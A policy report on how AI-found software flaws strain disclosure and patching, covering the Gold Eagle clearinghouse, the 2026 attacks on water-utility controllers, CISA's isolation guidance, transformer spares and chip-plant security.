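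Some of those maintainers were unimpressed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Experts have examined curl for decades, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most software. But the complaint about severity extends beyond curl. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, and maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly everything is rated urgent, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first, the same problem steel mills had with A-1 priorities in 1942.

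Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objects that Anthropic asks people to take its results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote of the low number of patches, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. According to its *About this dashboard*, it publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic wrote the finding down earlier, but not that the finding was correct.

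Automated validation may ease this bottleneck. A program that breaks into a test machine is far better proof of a flaw than a written description, and OpenAI's system reproduced about three-quarters of its candidates without waiting for human review. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated". Maintainers would then have to handle the reports, and there are very few of them. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* covers a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Many are volunteers. Michał Górny, who prepares software packages for the Gentoo version of Linux, argues in *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) that even reports that include a patch take work, because somebody has to check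 that the patch is valid and breaks nothing else.

### Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready

By convention, a finder keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic follows this rule, which is meant to give users time to update before attackers learn the details. It depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, which is becoming less likely. The number of Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650 between September and November. When many people, including attackers, search the same code with similar tools, they find the same flaws.

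Details of a flaw can also leak before the agreed publication date. This happened with a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that many business systems use, so the research firm Calif published it on 17 November. Hackaday reports that the developers released fixes the same afternoon. Calif had a similar experience a month earlier with the PHP flaws that CISA was slow to catalogue. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use one of those flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that nobody knows how the attacker got the details.

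Maintainers have begun to handle less severe flaws in public. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public. This saves effort and lets volunteers share the work, but it also tells attackers about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The risk is low if the severity ratings are right.

The consultancy Mandiant reported in March 2026 that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. The average can only include flaws that attackers used, and a few that a spy agency exploited in secret for months would lengthen the average lead, so it does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch is available. When they do, installing patches faster is no defence, and operators have to rely on workarounds, detecting intruders, or equipment that cannot fail dangerously.

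### Getting patches onto machines

Software that updates itself can install fixes very quickly. In October a researcher showed that secret keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, were so badly made that anyone could work them out and impersonate a site. Google's Chrome browser blocked the affected certificates within two hours of the report, and Mozilla's Firefox within three, according to Hackaday. For browsers, then, the slow step is writing the patch, so money spent on finding and fixing flaws protects people quickly.

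Most of the software that operators run does not work like that. The Java fix requires replacing Java everywhere it is installed, including the copies packaged inside other applications, and the tools companies normally use to find outdated components do not detect the flaw. Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in a single batch in October, up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft attributes the volume to AI. The number of administrators who have to test and install the fixes has not grown at the same rate.

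Hospitals are the most quoted example of slow patching. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that critical security updates for hospital equipment take 491 days on average. IFP gives no source, but the number may come from a 2024 presentation on its reading list, which contains statistics on hospital security from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. It is unclear how the average was measured or whether it includes devices that hospitals never patch. The figure is best read as "more than a year", which is plausible because a hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to approve a change to a scanner or an infusion pump, then take the machine out of use to install it.

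### Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate scans, discover and validate flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, starting with the most important. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

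Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it put the cyber domain on "a wartime footing", but AI companies and operators take part voluntarily. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further in one respect, requiring makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of them.

The order also provides no new money. Section 2(e) directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities. Those grants would support discovery, the stage that needs the least help.

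Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Those that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Staff at CERT/CC, the university's coordination centre, can then contact the makers of the affected software and agree with them on when to publish the flaw. This is most useful when one flaw affects dozens of products, since no single maker knows everyone who needs to be told.

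The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but it gave no numbers. The government does not appear to have published any results since September, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws have been reported or repaired.

### Objections, replies and what the critics concede

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts. She told Cybersecurity Dive that it lacks the funding for a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. If each report took an analyst one working day, the 650 or so that Anthropic alone sends to maintainers each month would occupy about 30 people. The Software Engineering Institute replies that automation and AI will analyse and rank the reports before any reach CERT/CC. That should help with sorting, but persuading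 a reluctant manufacturer to fix its product, or settling a dispute over who publishes first, cannot easily be automated.

Moussouris also worries about keeping so many unpatched flaws in one place, since a single break-in could expose weaknesses in a thousand software projects. SC Media noted at the launch that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data. In November the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, disclosed that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. CyberScoop reported no connection with Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon, but the break-in shows that the Treasury, which is in charge of Gold Eagle, is a target.

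Lorenc expects most people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to the software's maker and to use the clearing house only for flaws that need national coordination. If he is right, the clearing house will have a lighter workload and a smaller database, but the database would still hold the flaws an enemy would most want. Gold Eagle could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting technical details once a maker has them and by keeping working attack programs on machines with no network connection.

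People who distrust the state's motives also worry about the NSA's role, because the agency helps to defend American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and knowing about an unpatched flaw is useful for both. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese spies benefit from the reports. Section 2(d) involves the NSA in the clearing house and does not bar it from using reported flaws for spying. A published rule against such use would have few drawbacks and might bring in researchers who would otherwise stay away.

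Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, thinks the government should not have built Gold Eagle. He argues that private companies already do the work well, and that Congress gave the public part of the job to CISA, which the administration then weakened. He would restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with operators. Moussouris adds that researchers have trusted CERT/CC and CISA for years, while the Treasury has no such history. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA responds that it helps run Gold Eagle, which supplements private work.

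Stamos's criticism of the choice of department is convincing because the Treasury has little to offer a water company. His claim that the private sector is enough is harder to accept, as the industry's own clearing houses show.

The critics see some use for Gold Eagle. Moussouris says that checking reports, removing duplicates and routing fixes to everyone affected would be "real value if it is executed well". She doubts that Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning, since researchers will go on scanning whatever they like, but thinks it could stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc values the government's ability to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Intelligence agencies know which systems interest foreign hackers, so they can help maintainers and operators decide what to fix first. Moussouris also wants the Treasury to record a baseline now, because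 otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would include how many days each stage takes as well as how many reports arrive.

Companies also have reason to be cautious about reporting flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

### The industry's own clearing houses

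Three private efforts began within a few months of one another: Lightwell from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Lightwell is the largest of those with public results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the project has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers, and has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java components since June.

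Lightwell provides patches for older versions of open-source software. Maintainers' free patches usually fix the newest version, but a bank may run one several years old because upgrading would break other programs. When a customer reports a flaw in the exact version it uses, Red Hat judges how serious it is, writes a patch for that version, agrees the change with the open-source project, and delivers a finished, digitally signed copy. The customer only has to test and install it, so Lightwell speeds up distribution and removes some of the work of installation.

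The early adopters are Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Visa and other large financial firms, which can pay for this service and have staff to install the patches. A town water office lacks both the money and the staff. Other users benefit when Red Hat's fix goes back into the shared project, but patches for old versions go to paying customers, and small operators are especially likely to run old versions. A public clearing house could help by publicising existing patches for old software and paying for patches that no customer will fund.

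AI companies have also given money and computing time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new $35 million fund of credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for more scanning or for help with drafting patches, but volunteers can't use them for living expenses.

### Two proposals for public money

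IFP published its Operation Patchlight proposal in August 2025, before Glasswing or Gold Eagle existed. The plan would cost $2.4 billion over three years. About $1.4 billion would go to non-profit organisations that use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, partly to pay the people who inspect the patches. The other $1 billion would fund fast grants to companies and non-profits building AI tools for defenders of critical infrastructure. The government would also ask AI companies for at least $1 billion a year, for five years, in free or cheap use of their models.

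The tools would help system administrators at hospitals or power plants. If a patch conflicted with other software on the network, they would suggest changes to make it compatible and write the documentation. IFP recognises that finding flaws before attackers do is not enough, and that sellers of security software neglect small, poor organisations.

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argue for concentrating on triage, translation and distribution. Triage means picking out the few flaws that matter. Translation means turning a technical notice into instructions a particular operator can follow. The PHP flaws show why translation is necessary. Attackers used them to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP, and few firewall owners would think that a warning about a language for websites applied to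 them.

In the invented example, operators who install 300 of 1,000 patches at random close 30 of the 100 dangerous flaws. If Patchlight's first part tripled the supply of patches, operators would not install any more of them. If its assistant doubled installation to 600, they would close 60. With perfect triage, they could close all 100 without installing more patches, but nobody can predict perfectly which flaws attackers will use. If experts could identify half of the dangerous flaws, operators would install those 50 patches, choose the other 250 at random, and close about 63. Mediocre triage therefore does about as well as doubling the number of patches operators install, and it needs far fewer people because one central team can sort flaws for the whole country.

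Triage is not enough, however, because operators still have to install the patches that matter, and a plant with no engineer cannot do so. Patchlight is at least meant to address this problem, but nobody has shown that an AI assistant can safely change the software on a ventilator or a pump controller, where a bad patch may do more damage than the flaw. The grants would also go to the companies that make the tools, and the tools would help only where somebody has time to use them.

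Events since 2025 have strengthened the case for moving Patchlight's money towards the later stages. AI companies now pay for much of the scanning themselves, so additional government funding would partly go to work that the government already gets for free. Paying maintainers still makes sense, especially for software that updates itself. For other software, officials could try the assistant at a few dozen hospitals and water utilities and compare how long patches take there with similar sites that lack it. They would have to measure the baseline themselves, because nobody can trace the source of the 491-day figure.

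## Hardening electricity, fuel and water systems

In the largest wave of attacks on American water systems in 2026, attackers reached programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves, because utilities or their contractors had left them open to the internet. Many of the controllers sat directly behind a cellular modem. The official accounts don't mention a new software flaw, so faster patching would probably have done little to stop the attacks.

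### The water attacks of summer 2026

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Braham's treatment plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but staff kept the system running by hand. Maple Plain also maintained service but declared a local emergency to support its response.

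The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead federal agency for water security, described the method on 30 July in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which stopped operators from monitoring their equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some had flooding. At least one organisation found that someone had altered the controllers' programs at several sites. CISA (2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

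The harm to a utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual control and on what the controller did. Losing a controller that only monitors a tank is less serious than losing one that runs a pump.

The known number of victims grew over the summer. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July, and in early August ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) put the figure at 12 or more, citing unnamed sources. EPA later officially counted more than 100 systems in 12 states during 2026, according to RedState's *IT Breach at New Colorado Water System* (2026), which relayed a Fox News report. These figures cover targeted systems, many of which had no serious disruption. Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an official saying all nine affected systems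 in Michigan were operating safely.

The attacks were geographically concentrated. A CSIS tally in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 in Minnesota and three in Georgia. This may be because neighbouring towns often hire the same integrator, a contractor that installs and connects control equipment. The FBI and EPA found similar network set-ups at several victims, which let an attacker reuse one method on many customers. Minnesota may also have looked harder for attacks than other states did.

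US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their July notice. Federal agencies had warned about this kind of attack in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), 110 days before this one began, and had updated the warning on 22 July. Although this information was good and freely available, some exposed controllers remained online.

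Utility staff did most of the immediate work. CISA pointed them to the manufacturer's instructions for regaining access to a locked controller, EPA held a public webinar, and the FBI investigated. WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing body, briefed its roughly 400 members on a call, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Those members are a small share of the country's water systems, and the systems that don't join such bodies probably need the most help.

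EPA says that since the 2025 financial year it has found more than 900 vulnerabilities in over 650 water systems and helped remove about 700 of them. Those 650 systems are little more than 1% of the country's community water systems. EPA also says it gave direct technical assistance to about 15,900 utilities, though it is unclear how much help each received.

In August, intruders entered two small Colorado water systems, changed pumping cycles and disabled alarms before the operators regained control. The governor's office said water quality was unaffected. This kind of interference could be more dangerous than a lockout because operators may not notice a disabled alarm, whereas they notice a lost connection at once.

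### Why quick repairs are difficult

A water company can change a password in minutes, but most other weaknesses in its equipment take much longer to remove. Controllers can stay in use after the manufacturer stops supporting them, and then nobody writes patches. If a utility replaces 5% of its controllers each year, a rule that applied only to new purchases would take ten years to reach half of them.

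Operators can wait for a planned shutdown to harden a power station, but a water system has to stay pressurised at all times. Staff can work on one pump while a second runs, but a small town may have only one.

Safety rules slow changes further. Some controllers exist only to shut a process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Engineers test and certify these controllers' hardware and software together, so they have to assess even a small patch and perhaps repeat the tests. Skipping this step to meet a cybersecurity deadline could disable the shutdown protection.

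Suppliers also connect to utilities' systems remotely. Turbine makers monitor their machines for signs of wear, and integrators log in to fix pumping stations without driving to them. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense writes in the trade magazine POWER that most utilities assume they are more isolated than they are, and that audits often find undisclosed connections. His company sells security services, but CISA gave a similar warning in its alert, saying that even well-run water utilities might have modems missing from their records.

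The number of owners makes all of this harder. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems, including about 50,000 community systems and places such as schools and campsites with their own supply. Most cannot employ a security engineer. However, an academic quoted in Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) says many utilities use replacement projects to build systems that better withstand attacks and disasters, so it is a mistake to think of the sector simply as old. Adding a manual valve or a separate network costs least during these projects, because the crew has already dug up the old equipment.

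### Six measures, and why the order matters

A utility has to start with an inventory of its equipment and every connection to it, because staff can't disconnect a modem they don't know about. Staff need to walk round the sites as well as scan the network, since a scan of the utility's own internet addresses can miss a modem on a phone company's network.

The next step is to separate the office network from the one that runs the plant. With a tested boundary between the two, Colonial Pipeline might have shut down only its billing systems and kept the fuel flowing.

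The utility can then control the remote access that remains. A contractor logs in to a guarded gateway instead of connecting directly to a pump controller. The gateway checks who they are, admits them only for an agreed period and records what they do. Many controllers also have a switch that blocks changes to their programs, and the FBI and EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position except during an update. These steps would have blocked the route that attackers used in July, with little disruption to maintenance.

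The next step is to back up each controller's program and settings and store the copies where an intruder on the network cannot change them. Staff also have to check that a copy is clean, or they may reload the attacker's changes. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* says a utility should hold its own copy even if its integrator has one. If an attack hit 30 towns that share an integrator, all 30 would need its help at once.

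Manual operation keeps the service running while staff restore the controllers. It requires people who know which valves to turn, and fewer remain as experienced operators retire from plants that have run automatically for years. Spare equipment comes last because it is expensive and protects against less common problems, such as physical damage or a controller that nobody can recover. A small water system may need only a spare controller with the right program already loaded, while the electricity grid may need a spare transformer that weighs hundreds of tons.

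### CI Fortify: isolation and recovery

CI Fortify, which CISA introduced on 5 May 2026, covers the later measures in this sequence. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, described it in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) as a plan for when cybersecurity fails. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA tells operators of operational technology (OT) to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that "threat actors will have some access to the OT network". The assumption is based largely on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that US officials believe was preparing to sabotage infrastructure if war broke out over Taiwan.

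The guidance has two objectives, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting vital equipment from every outside network while still delivering the service for "weeks to months". Recovery means being able to replace or rebuild that equipment, or run it by hand, if isolation fails.

Operators who assume that attackers are already inside need to be able to rebuild a plant as well as isolate it. Disconnecting its network stops intruders from sending commands or watching the results, but it does not stop a program they have already installed and set to run on a certain date. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, could spread on USB sticks to machines with no internet connection.

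CISA modelled its advice on the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which set a firmer target of three months in isolation. The guidance is voluntary in both countries. CISA has also begun assessing a few operators, giving priority to those that serve the military, but it has published no results. Its regional offices, which do much of the work, have lost many staff to cuts.

### How a mid-sized utility could run alone for weeks

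In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners published detailed steps for isolation. Suppose a water utility tries to follow them. It serves 100,000 people and has one treatment plant and 30 remote pumping stations, wells and tanks. All figures in this example are invented.

Managers first identify the service they have to maintain. The utility normally delivers 12 million gallons a day, but the hospital, the fire service, a nearby military base and basic household needs take only 8 million. An electricity company can cut off some customers to save power for others, but Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that a water system is not designed to work that way. The utility would therefore have to reduce demand across the town, for example by banning lawn watering.

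Engineers then list every connection to the equipment that delivers those 8 million gallons, and look for less obvious dependencies. Operators may log in to the plant's control screens through a server in the head office, so cutting the office link could lock them out. The controllers may set their clocks over the internet. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that recovery can also depend on licensing servers, which confirm over a network that a customer has paid for the software. The utility needs its own copies of these services inside the plant network, or a written agreement with the supplier that the software will run without them.

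The remote sites are the most expensive part. If they report to the plant over the utility's own radio network, little changes when the outside links are cut. For sites that use a mobile phone network, the Australian agency and its partners accept that full physical isolation may be impossible and recommend strong encryption from a separate device. Encryption does not help if the phone network is down. Visiting each of the 30 sites four times a day, at 45 minutes per visit including the drive, takes 90 hours of work a day. That requires 12 people on shift every day, or about 16 on staff, and a utility of this size may employ fewer field operators.

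The utility also needs fuel and treatment chemicals. If the grid fails as well, the utility's generators burn 1,000 gallons of diesel a day. Its tank holds 5,000 gallons, so running them for three weeks would take another 16,000. Hospitals and phone companies would want the same fuel, and the terminals that supply it may be short of power. Chemicals pose the same problem. A contract for priority delivery doesn't help if the supplier has promised priority to all its customers.

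Staff then write, print and rehearse an isolation plan. In the Australian agency's example of an imaginary electricity transmission company, operators disconnect in stages as the threat grows. They first turn off access for people working from home, then access from the company's offices, and then all links between office and plant networks. After that they drop less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally they isolate the vital equipment completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. It should test all its vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal how it depends on the others.

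A power company faces an extra difficulty because it has to match supply and demand from second to second, in coordination with its neighbours and the grid operator. Cutting its links to them can itself endanger the supply. Castellanos recommends communication paths that don't rely on commercial phone networks, and an engineering study of which substations can run as islands, separately from the wider grid.

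### What isolation costs

Operators who isolate their equipment lose much of what they gained by connecting it. They lose the remote tuning that saves fuel, and a fault that a manufacturer could have diagnosed in an hour has to wait for a technician to travel to the site. Software falls behind on patches, and outside security firms can no longer monitor the network. Staff bring in files on USB sticks, which can also carry malicious programs, and the machines that check those sticks may be out of date too.

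Suppose full isolation costs the water utility $50,000 a day in overtime, fuel and delayed maintenance, and a successful attack would cost it $10 million. A month of isolation costs $1.5 million, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of such an attack that month by at least 15 percentage points. Turning off remote log-ins for staff might cost $2,000 a day, or $60,000 a month, and would need to lower the chance by only 0.6 points, so it makes sense to disconnect in stages.

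If the attack would cost the whole town $100 million, the thresholds fall to 1.5 points and 0.06 points. A manager who counts only the utility's own losses will therefore disconnect too late. Government can help by sharing intelligence about when the danger has risen. For electricity, the energy secretary could also order a disconnection under section 215A in a declared emergency.

A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, is a compromise that keeps part of the benefit of remote access. A supplier can still watch a turbine's temperature but can't send it a command. The diode needs careful installation because many programs fail if they don't receive a reply.

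There is a very strong case for taking controllers off the open internet, because a gateway still allows remote maintenance. The ability to isolate completely is probably worth paying for at sites that supply a military base or a large city. A town with two operators should first make sure it has manual valves that work and a clean backup. Those measures helped in July, but nobody has yet tested months of isolation in a real crisis.

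### Project Armor and AI-FORTS

Preparing for isolation takes engineers and new equipment. Energy sites may get some help from Project Armor, run by CESER, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. SecurityWeek reports that within two years CESER wants to rank and harden the energy infrastructure that serves national security sites, and to direct the installation of cyber and physical upgrades.

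There is little public evidence of progress towards these goals. The department does not appear to have published a budget for Project Armor, a list of sites or any results, and no independent evaluation seems to exist. The department has good reasons to keep the names of vulnerable sites secret, but it could still publish how many sites it has assessed, how many have finished their upgrades, and how long those sites can now run without outside connections.

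AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems) is CESER's research programme on AI and energy security. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes its aims as reducing exposure to AI-enabled attacks, improving defences that use AI, and making the AI in energy systems trustworthy. In April, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced one of the programme's products, a test centre at the laboratory for AI models that help to run the grid.

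Another AI-FORTS project, C2E2, searches grid data for signs of an attack. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) claims that C2E2 lets utilities detect a threat and locate its source. CESER funded C2E2 in 2024, according to Sandia Lab News, so the project predates the Trump administration's 2025 AI policies, with which the department now aligns the programme.

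Detection claims need outside testing because attacks are rare. If a tool checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get ten false alarms a day and perhaps no real attack all year. Locating the source would shorten each investigation, so C2E2 could be useful even with many false alarms. In a convincing trial, independent testers would attack a copy of a utility's network without warning the staff using the tool, then publish how many attacks the staff caught and how much time they spent on false alarms.

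### The 100-day electricity plan of 2021

The Biden administration tried a shorter, narrower effort. On 20 April 2021 the Energy Department, CISA and the electricity industry began a 100-day plan to get utilities to install technology that monitors their control networks. Many utilities monitored their office networks closely but could not have detected an intruder in their control networks. The plan was voluntary, and the utilities bought and ran the technology themselves.

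By late July, the White House said, more than 150 utilities serving almost 90 million residential customers had installed such technology or agreed to. These were about 5% of the country's electric utilities but supplied well over half of its households. President Biden formally announced a wider initiative for control systems on 28 July, and CISA published preliminary security goals for all sectors in September. The administration later extended the approach to gas pipelines, water and chemicals.

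The plan shows that officials can quickly recruit large utilities for a specific task with a short deadline. It is much weaker evidence that the utilities became safer, because the total included both utilities that had installed the technology and those that had only promised to, and the government published no count of intrusions found. Most small utilities did not join, as the weakest-link problem would suggest.

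Monitoring can also conflict with isolation. Some utilities send their sensor data to an outside company, which compares it with data from others to look for patterns. A utility that disconnects under CI Fortify would lose that help when it needed it most, unless it had people who could interpret the data on site or a one-way link to send it out.

### Transformers and the April 2026 determinations

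Monitoring and backups cannot repair a burned-out transformer. Utilities order large transformers to individual designs, and delivery can take years. A compatible spare nearby cuts the wait to the weeks needed to move and install it. Spares therefore limit the harm whether the damage comes from a cyberattack, a storm or a shooting.

Utilities can share spare transformers. If 20 utilities each have an independent 1% chance of losing a transformer in a given year, the chance that two or more lose one is about 1.7%. A single shared spare would therefore be enough in most years, provided that it fits all their sites. A coordinated attack could destroy several transformers at once, so a wartime pool has to be larger than one sized for ordinary accidents.

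On 20 April 2026 President Trump issued five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act. The one on grid equipment covers transformers, circuit breakers, protective relays, the special steel in transformer cores and the tools for making them, according to PRIA, which summarises federal documents. All five waive the usual requirements for Title III spending, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* explains.

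The determinations do not directly require companies to do anything, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* compares them with President Biden's determinations of June 2022, which also covered transformers. Nearly four years later, federal officials still cited shortages and long delivery times as limits on the grid, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

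No award for transformers under the April determination appears to be public, and little time remains to make one before Title III expires on 11 December.

If the department does spend money on transformers, a promise to buy spares over several years would do more good than a large order now. Factories are already full, so an urgent order would mostly take production slots from utilities that need transformers for new substations. A longer commitment would give manufacturers a reason to expand. Officials would also have to settle who stores the spares, who may use them and who pays to move them, because a spare can shorten a blackout only if it fits a damaged substation and can be carried there by rail.

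## Securing chip fabrication

Like a waterworks, a chip plant, or fab, uses computers to control physical equipment. Many of these computers are old, and engineers can rarely stop the equipment to update them. Ownership is much more concentrated in chipmaking, though, with a handful of large companies making nearly all advanced chips. A government can therefore reach these companies easily, but a failure at one can delay products around the world.

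### What computers do in a chip plant

An advanced chip takes about three months and more than a thousand steps to make. Machines that the industry calls tools build up layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Each tool has its own computer, which often runs an old version of Windows and follows a recipe of settings such as temperature and gas flow. The tool's maker normally supplies the computer and its software, so the plant cannot freely change them.

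A scheduling system assigns each batch of wafers to a tool and a recipe, and robots carry the batches to the tools. If the scheduling system fails, production can stop even though every tool works.

The plant also holds its customers' design files, which describe every layer of a chip. A rival may want the plant's own process recipes more than these designs, because a design is of little use to a factory that cannot make it. Tool makers' engineers also need access to diagnose faults. They use remote links or bring in laptops and USB sticks, any of which can carry malware in or secrets out.

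An attacker could therefore stop production, steal designs and recipes, or alter the chips. There are well-documented cases of the first two.

### The TSMC infection of 2018

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. On the evening of 3 August 2018, its staff connected a new tool that had arrived with malware on it. They were supposed to scan the tool on an isolated system first but did not, according to Ted Chen of the Taipei Times. The malware was a variant of WannaCry, a program that copies itself between machines and had spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017.

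Many of TSMC's tools ran Windows 7 without the patch. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said that TSMC needed the tool makers' help to patch them and could do so only while the tools were idle. Tools in different plants shared a private network, and TSMC later acknowledged in its annual report that its firewalls had failed to stop the malware from spreading. Infected tools crashed or restarted repeatedly. The malware encrypted no data and TSMC received no ransom demand, so the infection was probably an accident, as Wei said.

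Staff had recovered about 80% of the affected tools by Sunday afternoon and all of them by Monday 6 August, so the disruption lasted about three days. TSMC (2018) first expected to lose 3% of the quarter's revenue, then lowered the estimate to 2%, or about $170 million. It hoped to make up the delayed shipments in the following quarter. It finally recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million, about $85 million.

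That was roughly 1% of the quarter's revenue. In January 2019 a bad batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, cost TSMC NT$3,400 million, so chip makers already deal with accidental losses of this size. A deliberate attack on the scheduling system and its backups could disrupt production for much longer than three days.

TSMC faced little outside pressure to prevent the infection. Its chief financial officer said the company would owe customers no penalties for late delivery, and insurers covered only the theft of customers' personal data. Customers therefore bore the cost of late deliveries themselves. A similar externality leads power companies to spend too little on security.

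TSMC replaced a rule that people had to remember with a system that blocks any unchecked tool from the network. "The mechanism doesn't require human intervention," Wei said in ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). TSMC had installed tens of thousands of tools, and with that many installations even a rare lapse becomes likely. If each installation has a one in 10,000 chance of letting malware in, 30,000 installations have about a 95% chance of at least one infection.

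### Theft by hackers and by insiders

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* is the most detailed public account of a recent hacking campaign against the chip industry. Between March and June 2025, the security company saw three groups that it links to the Chinese state send deceptive emails to people in or around Taiwan's chip sector. One group posed as a graduate looking for work and wrote to recruiters at firms that make, package and test chips. Another approached bank analysts who follow the sector, and the third sent false security warnings to collect passwords.

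Proofpoint sells protection against such emails. It named no victims and reported no stolen designs, so its account is good evidence of attempts but weak evidence about losses. The account also suggests that export controls have made China keener to obtain chip technology, so governments that restrict sales should expect more attempted theft.

Attackers also target chipmakers' suppliers. Advantest, a Japanese company that makes chip-testing equipment, detected a ransomware attack on 15 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Leading Semiconductor Supplier Advantest Hit by Ransomware Attack* lists Samsung as an Advantest customer. Early reports mentioned no significant disruption to Advantest's factories, but in October the company disclosed that the attackers had stolen personal information (Kovacs, 2026, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*).

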